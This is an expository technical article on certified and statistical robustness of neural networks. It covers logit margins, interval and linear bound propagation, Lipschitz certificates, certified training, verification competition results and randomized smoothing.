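# Certified robustness and statistical prediction of behaviour change under perturbation

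## What it means for a perturbation to change an output

A machine-learning model can give one answer for an input and a different answer for a nearly identical input. The best-known cases come from image recognition. Given an image that a neural network labels correctly, an attacker can usually compute a change that is too small for a person to see but alters the label. Blur, sensor noise and bad lighting also change labels without an attacker. Researchers call a model robust to the extent that its output stays the same under such changes.

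Researchers study robustness in two main ways. Work on certified robustness tries to prove that no alteration below a given size can change the output. Statistical work estimates how often the output changes, or predicts which inputs it will change for. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction between verification against deliberate attacks and testing against random corruption, but it also lists statistical forms of verification, so the categories overlap. Both approaches use the same few definitions and a short piece of algebra.

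### Classifiers, margins and flips

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one option from a fixed list. For a photograph, the list might contain ten kinds of object. A language model acts as a classifier each time it produces a token (a word or a fragment of one). The input is the text so far, and the list is the model's whole vocabulary. A neural network first computes a number for each option, called its logit. The option with the largest logit is the top output. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total, which preserves their order.

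The margin is the top logit minus the runner-up's. Suppose a network gives a picture the logits 4.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and 1.0 for fox. The top output is cat with a margin of 1.5, which means that cat gets about 4.5 times the probability of dog. Some papers subtract probabilities instead of logits, which gives the same picture a margin of 0.61, so readers need to know which kind a paper reports. A logit margin doesn't mean much by itself, because multiplying every logit by ten raises the margin to 15 without changing any decision. The margin has to be compared with how far the perturbation moves the logits.

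A perturbation is a change to the input. It flips the input if it changes the top output. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, also count a perturbation as a flip if it makes another logit tie with that of the original top output, a convention that suits proofs.

This definition ignores whether the original output was correct, but some papers' definitions depend on it, so two papers can report different flip rates for identical behaviour. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, measure the margin from the correct label, so an input that the network already gets wrong has a negative margin and receives no guarantee. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, use "flips" for answers that go from correct to incorrect or back, and leave out changes from one wrong answer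 to another. They estimate that including those changes would raise their counts on multiple-choice tests by 20 to 40%.

### Whether any change flips the input, and how often one does

A worst-case claim must specify a perturbation set, which contains all the changes the claim covers. A common choice is every change of Euclidean length at most r, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual coordinates (for an image, its pixel values). Another is every change that moves no coordinate by more than a fixed amount. The worst-case question is whether any perturbation in the set changes the output for a given input.

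A claim about how often perturbations change an output needs a perturbation distribution, which specifies how likely each perturbation is. Examples are independent Gaussian noise on every pixel and motion blur of random strength. The frequency is then the probability that a perturbation drawn from this distribution changes the model's output on a given input.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, express both questions with one function. For a perturbed input x′, let s(x′) be the largest logit among the other options minus the logit of the original top output. The output flips when s(x′) ≥ 0. Formal verification checks whether this happens anywhere in the set, while Webb and colleagues compute the probability that it happens when x′ is drawn from the distribution. If nothing in the set flips the output and the distribution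 never leaves the set, that probability is zero. The converse nearly holds, but a probability of zero doesn't rule out isolated flipping points that a random draw never hits.

They argue for counting on practical grounds. Once someone finds a single change that flips the output, the worst-case answer is "yes", however common or rare such changes are. They give the example of a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. Nobody will train a perfectly robust one, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe enough to sell. Knowing that the failure probability is below some tolerated level is more useful for that decision than knowing only that the network is "not robust".

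The case for proof is that an attacker chooses the perturbation, so a flip that turns up once in a billion random draws is as useful to him as a common one. Failing to find a flip by searching is also weak evidence that none exists. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that stronger attacks broke many defences that had looked sound against earlier ones. A certificate proves that no perturbation in the stated set flips the output, so no attack limited to that set can succeed, however strong. However, most certification methods that scale to large networks are conservative, meaning they may decline to certify an input even when no perturbation in the set flips its output. A missing certificate is therefore not evidence of a flip, and a certified radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest flip.

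Estimates of how often an output changes can vary widely with the distribution of perturbations someone chooses, so a flip probability means very little unless that distribution is stated. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) tested a standard image network, ResNet-18, on slides of colorectal tissue. It labelled 90.68% of the clean images correctly. Their robustness score, the probability of a correct label after the perturbation, was 77.03% under random changes of colour saturation and 40.20% under motion blur. These scores are measured against the correct label, so they are not flip rates in the sense used here.

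### How far the logits have to move

Both questions lead back to one fact about logits. Call the top output a, let b be any other option, and write m for the margin. Suppose that a perturbation changes the logit of a by dₐ and that of b by d_b. Before the perturbation, a led b by at least m. Afterwards its lead is at least

m + dₐ − d_b ≥ m − |dₐ| − |d_b|.

If every logit changes by less than m/2, the two subtracted terms add up to less than m, so a's lead over b stays positive. This holds for every other option b, so a still has the highest logit. The output can therefore change only if some logit moves by at least half the margin.

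For the cat picture, the threshold is 0.75. If the cat logit falls by 0.75 and the dog logit rises by 0.75, both equal 3.25, so the condition cannot be relaxed when only the margin and the largest movement are known. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for the output to stay the same. Adding 10 to all three logits moves each by far more than 0.75, and the output is still cat.

Often one knows the overall size of the logit change and not the movement of each logit. Collect all the changes in a vector d with Euclidean length ‖d‖. A flip to some option b requires |dₐ| + |d_b| ≥ m. When two numbers have a fixed sum of squares, their absolute values have the largest sum if they are equal, which gives

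m ≤ |dₐ| + |d_b| ≤ √2 · √(dₐ² + d_b²) ≤ √2 · ‖d‖.

A flip thus requires the margin to be at most √2 times the length of the logit change. Kalita and Singh prove this for every input and every kind of perturbation, with no assumption about the classifier. They add that bounding dₐ and d_b separately by ‖d‖ would give 2 in place of √2. For the cat picture, the bound with 2 rules out flips only when the logit change is shorter than 0.75, while the bound with √2 rules them out up to 1.06. No such rule can go further, because the change that produced the tie has exactly this length.

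They also warn against mistaking a guaranteed result for evidence. If one measures the logit change on each perturbed image and selects the images whose margin exceeds √2 times that change, the algebra guarantees that none of their predictions flipped. Checking this can only reveal a bug in the code.

A certificate must be stated in terms of changes to the input, which a Lipschitz constant relates to changes in the logits. This constant is a number L such that an input change of length ‖δ‖ moves the logits by at most L‖δ‖. Combined with the inequality above, this means that no perturbation shorter than m/(√2·L) can change the predicted class. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved this for margins measured from the correct label, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still gives the same formula. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture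 Sensitivity* (2024) gives both this formula and the version for perturbations measured by their largest single coordinate. In that version the guaranteed size is m/(2L), with L measured in the same way, which is the half-margin condition expressed as a limit on the input change. For a real network, it is hard to find an L small enough to make either guarantee useful.

### A classifier that can be solved exactly

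Both questions have exact answers for a linear classifier with two classes. The classifier computes a score w·x + b, where x is the input, w holds one weight per coordinate and b is a constant. It returns one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative.

A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. Among all perturbations of a given length, the one that points along w (or straight against it) moves the score furthest, by ‖w‖‖δ‖. Bringing the score to zero therefore takes a length of at least

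r = |score| / ‖w‖.

Cohen and colleagues note that no perturbation shorter than this radius r can change the prediction, but a slightly longer one in the right direction does.

The general formula m/(√2·L) recovers this radius for some ways of writing the logits but not others. If the two logits are plus and minus half the score, the margin is |score|, L is ‖w‖/√2, and the formula returns r. If they are the score and zero, the decisions are the same on every input, but L becomes ‖w‖ and the formula returns r/√2, about 29% too little. The classifier is equally robust in both cases, but the second form gives a looser bound.

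Now add Gaussian noise, independent in each coordinate, with standard deviation s. The change in score w·δ is then also Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation s‖w‖. A flip happens when this change pushes the score past zero, so

flip probability = Φ(−|score| / (s‖w‖)) = Φ(−r/s),

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the same relation backwards, to get the distance to the nearest error from the error rate in noise.

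A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates. Noise of scale s on that many coordinates has a typical length of s√3,072, or about 55 times s. For an input with radius 1 the formula gives:

| Noise scale s | Typical length of the noise | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5 | about 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 0.25 | 13.9 | 0.003% |
| 0.5 | 27.7 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 55.4 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 110.9 | 30.9% |

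When s = 0.5, a typical draw of the noise is almost 28 times as long as the shortest change that flips the output, but only 2.3% of draws flip it. The score depends only on the part of the noise that lies along w, which has a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 3,071 directions supply nearly all of the length and don't affect the score, so adding more coordinates like these makes a typical draw longer without making a flip more likely.

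At s = 0.1, flips are too rare for anyone to draw enough samples to see one, even though a change only slightly longer than 1 can flip the output. The certificate covers only changes up to length 1, so it doesn't apply to almost every draw in the table. For a linear classifier, Φ can be used to convert the certified length into the flip probability and back. A neural network has a curved decision boundary, so the two usually have to be computed separately.

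### Changing the weights instead of the input

Large models take a lot of memory and computation, so people compress them. Quantization stores a model's weights, and sometimes its intermediate values, at lower numerical precision, such as 4 bits each instead of 16. Pruning deletes parts that seem to contribute little, from individual weights up to neurons and attention heads (the units that relate one token to another). Layer removal deletes whole blocks from a language model's stack of layers. The survey *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) counts it as a form of pruning, and *COMPACT* (2025) calls it depth pruning.

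None of these changes the input, but each changes the logits the model computes for it. The derivation of the margin condition used only the logits before and after the change, so the condition also holds for a compressed model. A decision can flip only if its margin was at most √2 times the length of the logit change. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, describes her study of compression as the parameter counterpart of work on input noise.

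The two questions change slightly for compression, because it is a single change applied to every input, with no new random draw for each one. "How often" now means the flip rate, the share of inputs or decisions that flip. *The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) nevertheless treats the effect of compression as if it were random. It studies quantized reward models, which score candidate answers so that a system can prefer one to another. The margin m is the difference between two answers' scores, and a flip is a change in its sign. The paper approximates the flip probability as Φ(−|m|/σ), where σ is the standard deviation, across many pairs of answers, of the shift that quantization causes in the margin. This is the linear formula with the margin in place of the radius and σ in place of the noise scale. The randomness here comes from variation across pairs, and whether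 the shifts behave like Gaussian noise has to be measured.

The worst-case question also applies to compression. Unless a weight lies outside the range of available levels, rounding it to the nearest level moves it by at most half the gap between levels. The question is then whether any combination of changes within that bound would flip the output for a given input. A certificate for the original model covers only changes to the input with the weights held fixed, so it does not answer this question.

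## Proving no change by bounding the network

For a linear classifier, dividing the score by the length of the weight vector gives the exact distance to the nearest input that flips the output. A neural network has no such formula because it alternates linear layers with a nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Verification programs instead compute a lower bound on the margin that holds across the whole perturbation set. If this bound is positive, no perturbation in the set flips the output.

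Such a program is sound if it never certifies an input when some perturbation in the set would flip the prediction. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the claim or finds a perturbation that breaks it. An incomplete program can also return "unknown". Incomplete programs are much faster, and complete programs run them many times.

A network with two inputs is enough to show how the methods differ:

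h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

score = h₁ + h₂ − 1

The sign of the score decides the class, as in the linear classifier. At the input (1, 0), both hidden values and the score are 1. Suppose each coordinate can move by at most e. The task is to find how large e can be before the score can reach zero.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a range for every neuron, one layer at a time. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by the bottom of its input's range and each negative weight by the top. It does the reverse to find the highest value. For a ReLU, it applies the function to both ends of the range. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

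Here x₁ lies between 1 − e and 1 + e, and x₂ between −e and e. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ then lie between 1 − 2e and 1 + 2e. The score is therefore at least

2(1 − 2e) − 1 = 1 − 4e,

which is positive when e is below 0.25.

The true limit is twice as large. When e is at most 0.5, neither sum can be negative, so both ReLUs pass their inputs on unchanged. The x₂ terms then cancel, and the score is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) − 1 = 2x₁ − 1. Its minimum is 1 − 2e, which reaches zero at e = 0.5. IBP doesn't capture this cancellation because it keeps only a range for each neuron. The minimum of h₁ requires x₂ = −e and the minimum of h₂ requires x₂ = +e, but IBP adds them as if both could occur at once. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

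### Linear relaxation

CROWN, a method from 2018, avoids this error by working with linear expressions instead of ranges. It starts from the score and works backwards, replacing each neuron with an expression in the layer before it, until only the inputs remain. In the example, x₂ cancels and this gives 2x₁ − 1, so CROWN certifies every e below 0.5.

It gets the exact answer here because both ReLUs are stable, meaning that their inputs keep the same sign throughout the perturbation set. A ReLU whose input can take either sign is unstable, and no single line describes it. CROWN encloses it between two lines. If the input z ranges from l (negative) to u (positive), then, as Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, set out, the upper line is

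u(z − l) / (u − l),

which joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line is cz, where the slope c can be any number from 0 to 1. When the program wants a lower bound on the score, it uses the lower line for neurons with a positive coefficient and the upper line for those with a negative one.

The choice of c can affect how large a perturbation the bound certifies. At the input (1, 0.8) the score is again 1 and the true limit is again 0.5, but h₂ becomes unstable once e exceeds 0.1. With c = 0 the bound is 0.8 − 2e, which certifies up to 0.4, while with c = 1 it is 1 − 2e, which certifies the full 0.5. Every slope gives a valid proof, so a program can search for the best one by gradient ascent without losing soundness. The "α" in α-CROWN refers to this search.

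No choice of slope helps with the input (0, 0). The score there is −1, and the task is to prove that it stays negative. Both ReLUs have inputs between −2e and 2e, so both are unstable. Intervals bound each hidden value by 2e and the score by 4e − 1, which certifies e up to 0.25. The upper lines are h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + e and h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + e. Their sum is x₁ + 2e, so the score is at most 3e − 1, and the method certifies e up to one third. The true maximum score is 2e − 1, so the true limit is e = 0.5.

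### Branch and bound

Branch and bound closes this gap by splitting the problem into two cases, one where an unstable ReLU's input is positive and one where it is negative. The ReLU is linear in each case, and the program bounds the score again. If a case remains undecided, the program splits another neuron.

Take the input (0, 0) with e = 0.4. Linear relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.2, so it cannot rule out a flip. Now split on the sign of x₁ + x₂:

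- If x₁ + x₂ is negative, h₁ is zero and the score is at most 2e − 1 = −0.2, which settles this case.
- If x₁ + x₂ is positive, the bound is still 0.2, so the program also splits on the sign of x₁ − x₂. Both of the resulting cases have an upper bound of −0.2.

Three cases cover every possible perturbation, and all three keep the score negative. The same splits work for any e below 0.5.

| Method | Largest e at (1, 0) | Largest e at (0, 0) |
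|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Branch and bound | 0.5 | 0.5 |

α,β-CROWN is the best-known program of this kind. Its developers describe its parts in the report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It runs CROWN with optimized slopes on a graphics processor and branches on neurons that remain unstable. The "β" stands for the part that brings each branch's assumption, such as "x₁ + x₂ is positive", into the linear bound. An extension called GenBaB branches on functions other than the ReLU. For smaller networks the program can instead pass the problem to a general-purpose optimizer. Many verifiers also search for a flipping perturbation before they attempt a proof, since a single successful attack settles the question.

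### How hard the problem is

With n unstable ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs, so branching can take exponential time. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists expect, no algorithm can verify every such property in time polynomial in the network's size. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) cites the 2017 result together with a 2021 proof by Sälzer and Lange.

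For one VNN-COMP benchmark, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated random logical formulas for 3-SAT, the standard example of an NP-complete problem, and encoded each as a ReLU network with one hidden layer. An input that breaks the stated property exists exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, so a fast and complete verifier for all networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Four programs still solved all 100 of these instances in 2026. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the worst case and implies little about a particular network.

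Older problems have also become much faster to solve, for the same reason. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. Ladner and colleagues recall that the original verification runs took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. In 2026, three programs solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

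In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman and colleagues showed that many fast verifiers are special cases of one scheme, which encloses the graph of each neuron's activation function separately in a convex region. They used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bounds this scheme allows. These bounds were not much better than those of the existing fast methods, and a large gap remained between what they could certify and what attacks could break.

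The small network has this barrier too. At (0, 0), 3e − 1 is the best bound any method can get by enclosing the two ReLUs one at a time. The bound is loose at the corner (e, e), where h₂ is zero but its upper line allows e. Optimizing slopes can't tighten it, since that only searches among enclosures of single neurons. Adding a constraint on both neurons together, h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2e, which holds everywhere in the perturbation set, lowers the bound to the true maximum.

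Constraints of this type, called cutting planes, are one way past the barrier, and branching is the other. α,β-CROWN has included cutting planes since 2022. The 2026 competition gives a rough measure of how much the two techniques add, because one entry, SuperSimple, deliberately used neither. It searches for a counterexample, runs CROWN and α-CROWN, and then stops. On 200 instances from CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), SuperSimple proved none and α,β-CROWN proved 127. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the benchmark's designers had removed the images that plain CROWN could certify and SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. On a malware-detection benchmark, SuperSimple proved 120 instances and α,β-CROWN proved 121, so linear relaxation is nearly sufficient by itself for some networks.

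### Lipschitz certificates

Bound propagation must be repeated for each new input, but a Lipschitz constant describes the whole network and only has to be calculated once. For a single score, the certified radius is the absolute score divided by the constant. For several classes, Tsuzuku and colleagues divide the margin by the product of √2 and the constant.

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, as Delattre and Cao (2025) note in their tutorial *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*. The usual substitute is the product of the layers' constants. For a linear layer, the constant is the most by which the layer can stretch any vector. The ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its constant is 1.

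In the small network, the first layer stretches every vector by √2, and the output weights (1, 1) contribute another √2, for a product of 2. The score at (1, 0) is 1, and dividing it by 2 gives a certified radius of 0.5 in Euclidean length. In this case, that is the exact distance to the decision boundary.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually much larger than the network's true constant, because the layers don't all stretch most in the same direction. Consider a layer that doubles x₁ and halves x₂, followed by one that halves x₁ and doubles x₂. Together they change nothing, so the true constant is 1, but each layer has constant 2 and the product is 4. Ten such pairs give a product of about a million, which makes the certified radii about a million times too small. A local constant, which covers only the neighbourhood of a given input, can be much smaller than the global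 one, but it has to be calculated separately for each input and is hard to compute exactly.

A better solution is to build the network from layers whose constants multiply to a tight bound. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so a chain of such layers has constant 1, equal to the product of the layers' constants. The first layer of the small network is √2 times an orthogonal matrix, which is why its product was exact. Researchers call a network with constant at most 1 a 1-Lipschitz network.

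A Lipschitz constant of 1 does not restrict which decisions a network can make, because dividing all the logits of any network by its Lipschitz constant brings the constant down to 1 without changing any decision. But the division also shrinks the margins, and large margins are hard to get under this constraint. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) attribute the small margins of 1-Lipschitz networks to their limited capacity.

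Keeping matrices orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation, which has kept most 1-Lipschitz networks small. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reduced this computation enough to train networks with one to two billion parameters. It updates each orthogonal matrix by multiplying it by another orthogonal matrix close to the identity, computed as a matrix exponential. This keeps the matrix orthogonal, whereas an ordinary training step would make it slightly non-orthogonal. Each step is small, so a few terms of the exponential's power series are usually accurate enough. Once per pass through the data, *LipNeXt* replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

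LipNeXt also needs a way to combine information from different parts of an image. The usual choice is convolution, which computes weighted sums of neighbouring positions. The LipNeXt paper proves that a convolution on a single channel, with the image's edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if exactly one of its weights is non-zero and that weight is plus or minus 1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its features by one position and uses orthogonal matrices for the mixing.

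The attention mechanism of transformers is harder to bound. Delattre and Cao explain that it has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its internal scores grow with the square of the input. Variants with a finite constant exist, but their bounds grow with the length of the sequence and become useless at thousands of tokens.

### Training networks that are easier to certify

Verifying a conventionally trained network often fails because many of its ReLUs are unstable. Certified training changes the weights so that the bounds become tight. For each training example, the program propagates the perturbation set through the network and takes the worst margins the bounds allow. It then computes the training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) as though the network had produced those margins.

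The small network shows why this can work. If we replace it with score = 2·ReLU(x₁) − 1, the new network gives the same score as the old one for every perturbation of (1, 0) with e up to 0.5. Because x₂ no longer appears, IBP loses no precision and now certifies the full 0.5. How easy a network is to verify depends on its weights as well as on the function it computes.

Kaulen and colleagues note the surprising result that training with IBP, whose bounds are very loose, currently works better than training with tighter bounds. Training typically begins with the ordinary loss and a tiny perturbation set, then gradually enlarges the set and puts more weight on the worst-case loss. Newer methods also use attacks. SABR uses an attack to find a damaging point and propagates only a small box around it. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the IBP loss, which overestimates the worst case, and the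 loss that an attack achieves, which underestimates it. A sound verifier checks the finished network separately, so neither method weakens the final certificates.

Certified training lowers accuracy on clean images. In the report by Ladner and colleagues, a seven-layer convolutional network correctly labels 83.54% of clean images from CIFAR-10 (32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes) after training for changes of at most 2/255 per coordinate, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Accuracy falls to 57.19% after training for changes of at most 8/255. 1-Lipschitz networks show a similar tradeoff. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) reports that, with the layers it introduces, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 91.5% in a configuration tuned for accuracy and 74% in one tuned for certificates.

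At the larger radius of 8/255, certified accuracy has barely changed. Lai and colleagues list 35.3% for both plain IBP training and SABR, and the network in the 2026 competition reaches 35.49%. Clean accuracy has improved from 48.9% for the listed IBP network to 57.19%. Kaulen and colleagues found that much of the apparent difference between methods came from tuning. When they searched training settings equally thoroughly for every method, plain IBP was still competitive at 8/255. At 2/255, SABR gave better clean accuracy and MTL-IBP gave slightly stronger guarantees.

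They also warn that researchers commonly choose these settings on the test images. When they used separate images instead, every method did worse on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and they conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. The published percentages are therefore too high for new images, though this doesn't invalidate the certificate for any individual image.

Linearity grafting is a more direct way to remove unstable neurons. It replaces selected ReLUs with linear functions whose slope and offset the network then learns. A linear function needs no enclosure, so it adds no approximation error. Pruning a neuron is the special case in which slope and offset are both zero. Chen and colleagues proposed the method in 2022 to reduce the number of neurons a verifier must split. Han and Kim choose the neurons differently. They multiply the width of each neuron's range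 by the size of its outgoing weights to find the neurons that most loosen the next layer's bounds. They then fine-tune the network against attacks. They report local Lipschitz constants comparable to those of networks with certified training, without using certified training.

One of their lemmas is slightly too strong. It states that replacing unstable ReLUs with lines of slope at most 1 never increases the local Lipschitz constant. A counterexample is the network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). Its output is always zero, so its constant is zero, but replacing one of the ReLUs with the zero function raises the constant to 1. For replacement slopes between 0 and 1, the lemma does hold for the upper bound found by letting each unstable ReLU's slope vary independently from 0 to 1, which is the kind of bound a verifier uses. Grafting also changes the network, so the resulting certificate applies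 to the new network and not to the original.

### What verifiers and certified networks achieve

The table lists some of the strongest results from 2026, all for image classifiers. The first three rows come from Ladner and colleagues, who used certified training and α,β-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The other rows are LipNeXt results from Hu and colleagues.

| Dataset | Perturbation set | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
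|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per coordinate | 7-layer convolutional | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per coordinate | 7-layer convolutional | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 per coordinate | wide 7-layer convolutional | 41.89% | 28.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 36/255 | 512 million parameters | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 108/255 | 512 million parameters | 92.7% | 55.8% |
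| CIFAR-100 | Euclidean length 36/255 | 512 million parameters | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean length 36/255 | 2 billion parameters | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean length 1 | 2 billion parameters | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Radii in the two norms cannot be compared directly. Changing all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of about 111/255, so a Euclidean certificate of that radius would cover the whole perturbation set in the first row. LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of images at a slightly smaller Euclidean radius, 108/255, while a network trained for the per-coordinate set certifies 66.04% for that set. Conversely, a certificate for 2/255 per coordinate guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 2/255.

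The size of the LipNeXt networks explains part of their lead. Hu and colleagues compare their two-billion-parameter ImageNet network with BRONet, an 86-million-parameter 1-Lipschitz network by Lai and colleagues. At radius 36/255, BRONet reaches a certified accuracy of 37.6%, or 40.7% with artificially generated training images. LipNeXt reaches 41.2% without such images, only half a point above BRONet's best result. At radius 1 the improvement is larger, from 14.2% for an earlier network with 51 million parameters to 22.4%. In their scaling tests on 400 ImageNet classes, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, but increasing the depth from 64 layers to 128 made no real difference.

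More training data can matter as much as a new design. On TinyImageNet, the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt certifies 35.0% of test images at a perturbation radius of 36/255 without training on generated images. On the same test, *LipShiFT* (2025) reports 37.0% for an older residual network trained on generated images and 28.1% for its own 1-Lipschitz vision transformer.

For networks without a built-in Lipschitz constant, the competition best shows what verifiers can handle. Eleven teams submitted programs in 2026, up from eight the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track (about 94%). Vibecheck, built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

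That 94% is not a certified accuracy. It counts successful attacks as well as proofs, and almost a third of the instances involve sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. The harder benchmarks give a better idea of the limits:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Flips found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
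| TinyImageNet, residual network | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Hard cases from certified training | not listed | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| VGG16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The number of inputs that can change, and the number of nonlinear functions those changes affect, matter more. VGG16 is by far the largest image classifier here, yet α,β-CROWN solved every instance. Its perturbation sets range from a single pixel to the whole image, and proving that one pixel cannot flip the output is a much smaller problem than one would expect from the parameter count. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but 77 of their instances went unsolved, even though their designers had reduced the number of layers and attention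 heads.

Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. The benchmark's designers had removed almost every image for which they could find a flip, so they caution that the benchmark may not reveal an unsound verifier. ACT also returned ten incorrect results elsewhere in the competition, so its perfect score needs independent confirmation. Even α,β-CROWN had one result marked incorrect. A certificate is reliable only if the program that produced it has no bugs and handles rounding errors correctly. The organizers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

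Time limits also affect the certified accuracies. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Ladner and colleagues tested a wider version of the seven-layer network, which had a lower certified accuracy than the narrower one (60.28% against 66.04%). But α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14.33% of the images for the wider network, against 6.58% for the narrower one. If the networks were robust on all of those images, the wider one would reach 74.6% and the narrower one 72.6%. The wider network's certified accuracy may therefore be lower only because that network is harder to verify.

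Kaulen and colleagues doubt that longer verification runs are worthwhile for comparing training methods. Checking their SABR networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,585 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image and 227 hours with a limit of 100 seconds, but the set of best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy was the same. They recommend that researchers aim for networks that take little compute to verify.

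## Certificates from randomized smoothing

Methods that bound a network layer by layer produce bounds too loose to be useful for most large networks that classify full-size photographs. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) estimates that for typical deep image classifiers the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants lies between 10³⁰ and 10¹³⁰.

Randomized smoothing needs only the network's answers, not knowledge of its layers. It runs the network, called the base classifier, on many copies of the input with random noise added, and returns the most common answer. This vote defines a new classifier. If a large majority of the noisy copies get the same answer, no small change to the input can reverse the vote. Lecuyer and colleagues, and then Li and colleagues, proved early guarantees of this kind, but the radius within which they guaranteed the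 answer was smaller than necessary. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that can be proved from the vote shares alone when the noise is Gaussian.

### Why a small change cannot reverse the vote

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and we add independent Gaussian noise of scale s to every coordinate of an input x. The base classifier returns A for a share p of the noisy copies, where p is more than one half. If an attacker moves x by δ, the noisy copies come from a Gaussian centred on x + δ. Since we know nothing else about the base classifier, we have to find the smallest share of these new copies for which it could return A.

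The region where the base classifier returns A has probability p under the old Gaussian. The worst region is the one with the least probability under the new Gaussian, so it should consist of the points where the new density is smallest relative to the old. This is the reasoning of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell two distributions apart. For two Gaussians of equal scale, the ratio of the densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it rises in that direction. The worst region is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, which makes the worst base classifier a linear one. After the move, its share of A votes is

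Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/s).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 because a standard Gaussian variable falls below 2.33 with probability 99%. With s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, a perturbation of length 1 can reduce the share of A to 63% at worst. A still wins the vote as long as its share exceeds one half, which holds for every perturbation shorter than

R = s·Φ⁻¹(p).

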